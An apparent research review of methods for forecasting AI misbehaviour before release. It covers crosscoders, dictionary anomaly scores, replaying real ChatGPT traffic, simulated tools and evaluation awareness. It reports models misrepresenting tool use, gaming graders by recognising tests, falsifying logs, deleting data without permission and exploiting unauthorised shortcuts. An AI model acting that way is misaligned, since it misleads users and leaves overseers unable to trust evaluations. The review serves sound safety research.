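The penalty can shrink a real base-model direction to zero. Suppose a feature has strength 1, and the direction for its concept has a true length of 1.0 in the chat model and 0.15 in the base model. For a true length a, the crosscoder learns the length d that minimises (a − d)² + λd, which is a − λ/2, or zero if that is negative. With λ = 0.4, the learned lengths are 0.8 and 0, so the feature looks chat-only even though the concept is present in both models.

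Training may also split a concept that both models share into a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that fire together, because the penalty is the same as for one shared feature. Minder and colleagues found pairs of supposedly model-specific features that pointed in exactly the same direction.

To detect both faults, they calculated how much of each chat-only feature's direction best fits the base model's activations, and divided that by the amount that best fits the chat model's. A ratio near zero means the feature really is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near one means it is equally present in both. They calculated the ratio separately for the base reconstruction, where a split concept would appear, and for the reconstruction error, where a shrunken one would.

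In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B trained with the original penalty, most of the 3,176 chat-only features failed this check. Minder and colleagues then trained a version called BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features across a batch of inputs and doesn't penalise the length of their directions. Most of the chat-only features in this version passed the check.

They also added chat-specific features to the base model's activations and ran the chat model's remaining layers on the result. In the BatchTopK version, the half of the features that looked most chat-specific reduced the KL divergence from the chat model's predictions by 50% over the first few reply tokens, compared with 6% for the other half. With the original penalty, the features that looked most chat-specific did no better than the rest. This is strong evidence for the correction, because it tests the features' effect on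 predictions as well as their geometry. But even all the BatchTopK features together removed only 59% of the divergence over full replies, so the crosscoder misses much of what post-training changed.

About 40% of the BatchTopK version's chat-only features fire mainly at template tokens. To test whether those positions matter, Minder and colleagues gave the chat model's later layers its own activations at template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. The resulting predictions matched the chat model's at least as closely as when they added the most chat-specific half of the features. This agrees with Loos and Eberle's cache swaps, which traced several trained behaviours to template positions. However, a base model with little training on chat tokens may produce unusual activations there, which could be a simpler explanation for part of the 40%.

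Crosscoders don't settle whether post-training creates new concepts because, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge, they can't distinguish a new concept from an old one that now fires on different inputs. Galichin and colleagues describe the second kind of change.

### Dictionary error as a sign of unusual input

If a dictionary represents normal activations well, an unusual prompt should cause a larger error, activate more features, or both. Suresh and colleagues combine these signs in an energy score:

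F(x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / s + Σᵢ zᵢ · log[(1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ]

Here s is the median reconstruction error on the dictionary's training data, and pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active. A feature active on one example in ten has a weight of 2.2, and one active on one in a thousand has a weight of 6.9, so rare features raise the score more.

In a test on a small GPT-2 model trained only on simple stories without typos, adding typos to half the words raised the average score from 527.9 to 568.7. When only a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the method would be unreliable for judging individual prompts with mild changes.

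For larger models, Suresh and colleagues added typos to MMLU questions and left the instructions and worked examples unchanged.

| Model | Clean questions | Typos in 5% of words |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.7% | 51.01% |
| GPT-4o mini | 82.10% | 74.85% |
| GPT-5-thinking-nano | 91.26% | 86.45% |

As the number of typos grew, Llama's accuracy fell and more features became active in a dictionary trained on its chat activations. This shows only that feature activity and benchmark scores change together on average, and typos could cause both changes independently. A better test would check whether the questions that activate the most extra features are the ones the model starts getting wrong.

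The size of Llama's drop also needs explaining. In Brittlebench, the most damaging word changes lowered the same model's score by 9.4 points, although the typo setting could affect about half the words. For GPT-4o mini, typos in 75% of words lowered accuracy to 68.78%, so more than half of that loss had already occurred with typos in 5% of words. A difference in set-up between the clean and altered runs could explain this pattern, or the models may be very sensitive to the first few typos.

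Suresh and colleagues also tried to correct the unusual activations by fine-tuning Llama so that its features on error-filled speech transcripts moved towards their average on the clean text. Exact-match accuracy on questions about the transcripts rose from 49.45% to 58.33%, but accuracy on the clean text rose almost as much, from 59.97% to 67.88%. Most of the gain therefore probably came from something other than correcting the unusual activations.

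Dictionary error measures how far an input is from the dictionary's training data, which may differ from what is normal for the model. Galichin and colleagues found that with a dictionary trained on web text, ordinary chats have higher error even on the base model. A single start token can also dominate the average error. The number of active features can't flag an unusual prompt if the dictionary is TopK, because a TopK dictionary always uses the same number. A developer who wants to flag unusual requests to an assistant should train the dictionary partly on chats and score the template tokens separately from the user's words.

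## Comparing test prompts with real conversations

A test input can also count as normal if people often send similar inputs. To use that standard, researchers need a sample of real conversations, and for the most popular assistants, only the developers have a recent one. Before releasing a model, OpenAI now uses such samples to forecast how it will behave.

### Replaying old conversations with a new model

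In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues pick user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations. Software first removes account details and identifying information. For each message, they keep the conversation up to that point, called the prefix, and delete everything after it. The unreleased model then writes the next reply in an environment that resembles the live product.

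An automated audit searches these replies for new kinds of misbehaviour. A grading model, GPT-5 Thinking, also checks each reply for 20 known kinds, such as hateful content or false claims about using a tool. The team uses the share of replies with each kind of misbehaviour to forecast how common that kind will be after release. After release, the team runs the same graders on real traffic and compares the rates with the forecasts. Unlike Magpie's model-written requests, the prefixes contain what people wrote.

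The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and 200,000 with each of the others. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. Williams and colleagues left out Enterprise accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and traffic from the API and from OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. Their baseline distribution therefore covers only part of ChatGPT use, and typical inputs to other products may be quite different.

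### How good the forecasts were

For comparison, Williams and colleagues used OpenAI's Challenging Prompts, a set of real requests that had led earlier models to misbehave. They used both methods to predict whether nine kinds of forbidden content would become more or less common at each of three launches.

| Predictions counted | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
|---|---|---|
| All three launches, every change | 20 of 27 (74%) | 16 of 27 (59%) |
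| All three launches, changes of at least 1.5 times | 12 of 13 (92%) | 7 of 13 (54%) |
| GPT-5.4 only, changes of at least 1.5 times | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

The widely quoted result of 92% against 54% thus rests on 13 cases. Only four of them concern GPT-5.4, the one launch for which the team fixed its forecasts before looking at the outcomes, although it revised them after the release. Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where no model had failed any prompts. Without extremism, the score is 9 of 10 against 7 of 10. Developers also can't know before release which rates will change by a factor of 1.5, so the first row is a better guide to how often they could trust a prediction.

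Forecasting the rate itself is harder. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 results, per 100,000 replies.

| Fault | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Presenting as true what the model's reasoning indicates is not | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
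| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median forecast error of a factor of 1.5 across the launches. The forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model uses the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search, was too low by a factor of 21.

Across 60 combinations of fault and launch, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. A high correlation is easy to get here, because some faults are about a hundred times as common as others and stay that way from one model to the next. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a baseline that reuses GPT-5.2's rates. The simulation did not beat that baseline on the team's preregistered score either (p = 0.66). It was closer to the actual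 rate in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Replay seems most useful for spotting large changes, and it adds noise where little has changed.

### Real messages in the wrong set-up

To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate of a fault when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations, and r(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

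r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first bracket is the effect of using older conversations. The second compares replay with real use for the same model and period, so a value far from 1 points to error in the simulation. The largest errors came mostly from the second bracket. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21.

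The team suspects that the software it used to generate replies differed from the live product's, and has since addressed this. A test made entirely of real messages can therefore still misjudge a model if the surrounding system differs from the one people use. Outside researchers run the same risk when they replay chats with a different system prompt or different tools.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reduces the problem by comparing one simulation with another. OpenAI had GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, answer prefixes from GPT-5.5's conversations. If the simulation halves every rate, a rise from 10 to 20 appears as a rise from 5 to 10, but the ratio is still correct. This works only if the error affects both models equally, which is doubtful for a fault like calculator hacking that depends on how a model uses a tool. When GPT-5.5 replayed its own conversations, the median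 error was a factor of 1.2 for forbidden content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as misreporting completed work.

The main advantage of these forecasts is that anyone with the traffic data can check them later, but changes to the simulation can easily undo this. According to the card, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much since the GPT-5.5 launch that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened.

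Real traffic also changes over time. Williams and colleagues found that the median fault varied more from week to week under a single model than from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt during a deployment may explain part of this. The researchers suggest sampling from the most recent weeks, since an older sample may no longer be typical.

### How models tell tests from real use

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the test will underestimate its faults. Heidari and colleagues used a probe to look for the distinction between tests and real use in a model's activations, but researchers can also ask a model directly. Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's work on real conversations, replayed conversations and conventional tests. They showed each record to a fresh copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it to classify the record as real use or an evaluation. They also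 used a separate monitor to check the original reasoning for signs of metagaming, or reasoning about how the model will be graded, rewarded or monitored.

| Source of the input | Classified as an evaluation | Reasoning showed metagaming |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking | 100% | 76.03% |
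| SWE-Bench (software repair) | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The classifier identified most of the tests by their form. Its reasoning included references to exam-style questions and requests for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it misclassified came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork, and these look like benchmark items. So the 5% figure partly reflects the similarity between some real prompts and test prompts.

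A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about being tested unprompted. GPT-5.2 classified nearly every AIME record as an evaluation, but its reasoning on those problems rarely mentioned grading. A mathematics score may well be sound even when the question obviously comes from a test. The high metagaming rates on the scheming and reward-hacking tests are more worrying, because those tests measure whether a model behaves well when it could get away with behaving badly.

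Post-training can change how a model treats an unchanged prompt. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI's Schoen and Nitishinskaya followed an early version of the reasoning model o3 through reinforcement learning on capability tasks. The share of alignment tests in which the model stated that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6%. This training included no alignment tests. They warn that a model may later stop writing such reasoning down while still doing it. In one test about falsifying logs, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between the end of that training and the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for good reasons, or it may still be metagaming without writing it down.

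Replay may also resemble real use less closely for newer models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of an evaluation in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original traffic. Because the original traffic came from several models, OpenAI puts more weight on a direct comparison. In that test, a judge model mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one 42.6% of the time. But the judge's trouble telling the two apart doesn't show what Astra noticed while working. OpenAI also reports nearly identical metagaming rates in real and replayed traffic, which is better evidence that the simulation is realistic.

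The difference between Astra and Sol is harder to dismiss. Both started from the same prefixes, so neither the users' words nor the share of people who send them can explain why one model's output showed suspicion of a test more than three times as often as the other's. The trend seems to be continuing, since *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

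### Simulating tools

A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times in one task to read files, run programs and send requests over a network. Replaying the task with live tools could cause the damage that developers want to forecast, and the files may have changed since the original run. Williams and colleagues therefore had a language model write the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 Codex tasks from OpenAI employees, chosen from tasks where the full state of the code was available.

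A judge based on GPT-5.4 compared two continuations of the same prefix, one real and one simulated, and had to pick the real one. With a perfect simulation, it would be wrong half the time. It was wrong 11.6% of the time with a basic simulator, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator could also consult the original run, a copy of the code from the time of the task, a database of past tool responses and read-only versions of network services. This result is encouraging because the real runs came from GPT-5.4 and the simulated ones from GPT-5.5, which should have made them easier to tell apart. However, GPT-5.4 also served as the simulator, and a judge may miss mistakes that it would make itself.

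A more direct check is to compare how often faults occur in the simulation and in real traffic. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own coding tasks, most faults were about as common as in the real traffic. OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would commit serious overreach, such as deleting data without permission, more often than GPT-5.5, and its monitoring during internal use found increases of similar size.

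### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside researchers can't sample ChatGPT's private traffic. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tests whether they can instead use WildChat, a public set of a million conversations. WildChat's creators collected the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for consent to publish. Sheahan and Carroll took about 100,000 of them, had five OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.4 rewrite the last reply, and compared the rates of 19 faults in the new replies with the rates in recent ChatGPT traffic.

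The two sets of rates had a correlation of 0.65, and 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. An estimate of 10 per 100,000 is therefore compatible with a real rate of about 1 to 110 per 100,000. Estimates with this much error can separate very rare faults from common ones, but they are too imprecise for most decisions about a release. For the three models in the main paper, the average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations.

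WildChat did somewhat better at comparing models. When Sheahan and Carroll ranked the five models on each fault, the WildChat ranking and the real one had an average correlation of 0.57. The old conversations also elicited calculator hacking from GPT-5.1 at about the real rate. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which wrote the replies in those conversations, never did this, so a prefix can elicit a fault that it doesn't contain.

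The estimates were worst for six faults involving tool use or longer tasks, with errors about 37 times as large as for the other faults. The exact ratio means little because ratios between very small rates are unstable, but one would expect larger errors for these faults. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting, so someone auditing an agent would need a different collection of conversations.

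Outside auditors also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. Without it, the average error on misaligned behaviour rose from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0. The error rose much more for concealed uncertainty, where the grader has to know what the model was unsure about.

### What replay can't show

Rare harms may never appear in the sample. If a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is

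1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a fault occurs once in ten million conversations, a sample of one million has about a 10% chance of including it at least once. A 95% chance would require 30 million conversations. OpenAI doesn't expect its replays to measure anything rarer than one in 200,000 messages.

The audit for new faults has a similar limit, and there is little evidence of how sensitive it is. It would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release, but the team ran this check afterwards. Calculator hacking was also fairly common, and it was the only new misalignment the team knew of in the period.

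Old prefixes also can't contain requests that people make only once a new model or tool exists. For example, a model that can run a company's accounts will receive messages that nobody sent to its predecessor. Williams and colleagues tested replay between closely related models and caution against assuming that replay would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do.

Replay also doesn't show how users respond, because the conversation ends after the new model writes one reply. If the new model is more persuasive or more irritating than the old one, the forecast misses how that affects the user's next message. Preliminary experiments with several simulated turns did not noticeably improve the estimates, possibly because the simulated users were unrealistic. Shekkizhar and colleagues found that post-trained models often fail to write a plausible next user message.

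In longer conversations, the older model wrote all the earlier replies, so the new model continues from statements and promises in the assistant's turns that it might never have made. G. and Lindsey's results suggest that this matters, because models were more certain when reading their own text in the assistant's turn. The comparison between GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's prefixes includes this effect but mixes it with changes in what users asked. Researchers could separate the two by analysing first messages alone, since no model's reply comes before them.

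Finally, the forecast and the result both rely on the same graders. If the graders miss half of all deceptive replies in both, the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low.

### Why targeted tests are still needed

A targeted test puts a model in a situation that is rare in practice but would be serious if the model handled it badly. In the replay of 54,218 coding tasks, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 0.135% of GPT-5.6 Sol's runs and 0.063% of Astra's, which gives an estimate of how often employees will encounter a problem. OpenAI also gave both models extremely hard hacking exercises in which an unauthorised shortcut was available. At the highest reasoning setting, and without the product's safeguards, Sol made a substantial attempt to exploit the shortcut in 55.4% of cases and Astra in none. These exercises showed how Sol can behave under pressure,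 which ordinary traffic might reveal only after an accident.

Astra's zero is weaker evidence of good behaviour than Sol's 55.4% is of bad behaviour. Astra showed much more metagaming on these exercises than in the replay, mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible, so suspicion may have influenced its behaviour. OpenAI says the result doesn't establish that Astra would respect every boundary in real use.

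Artificial prompts can still produce much the same ranking of models as real ones. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned reply. Eleven of the models had published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial audit scenarios. For those models, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a correlation of 0.97. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations. Behaviour in ordinary chats may be informative about high-stakes behaviour, or Petri's overall score may depend mostly on ordinary faults such as made-up facts. If the second explanation is correct, the agreement is weak evidence about rare and dangerous behaviour.

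Williams and colleagues propose combining the two approaches by sampling more of the conversations in which harm is likely, then correcting for the extra sampling. Suppose risky requests make up 0.1% of traffic and a model fails on 0.5% of them. A random sample of 200,000 conversations would include about 200 risky ones and, on average, one failure. If the developer instead replays 10,000 risky conversations and finds 50 failures, multiplying the failure rate by risky requests' share of traffic gives 0.005 × 0.001, or 0.5 failures per 100,000 conversations. This estimate is far more precise and uses a twentieth of the computation, but it leaves out every failure in conversations nobody thought to label as risky.
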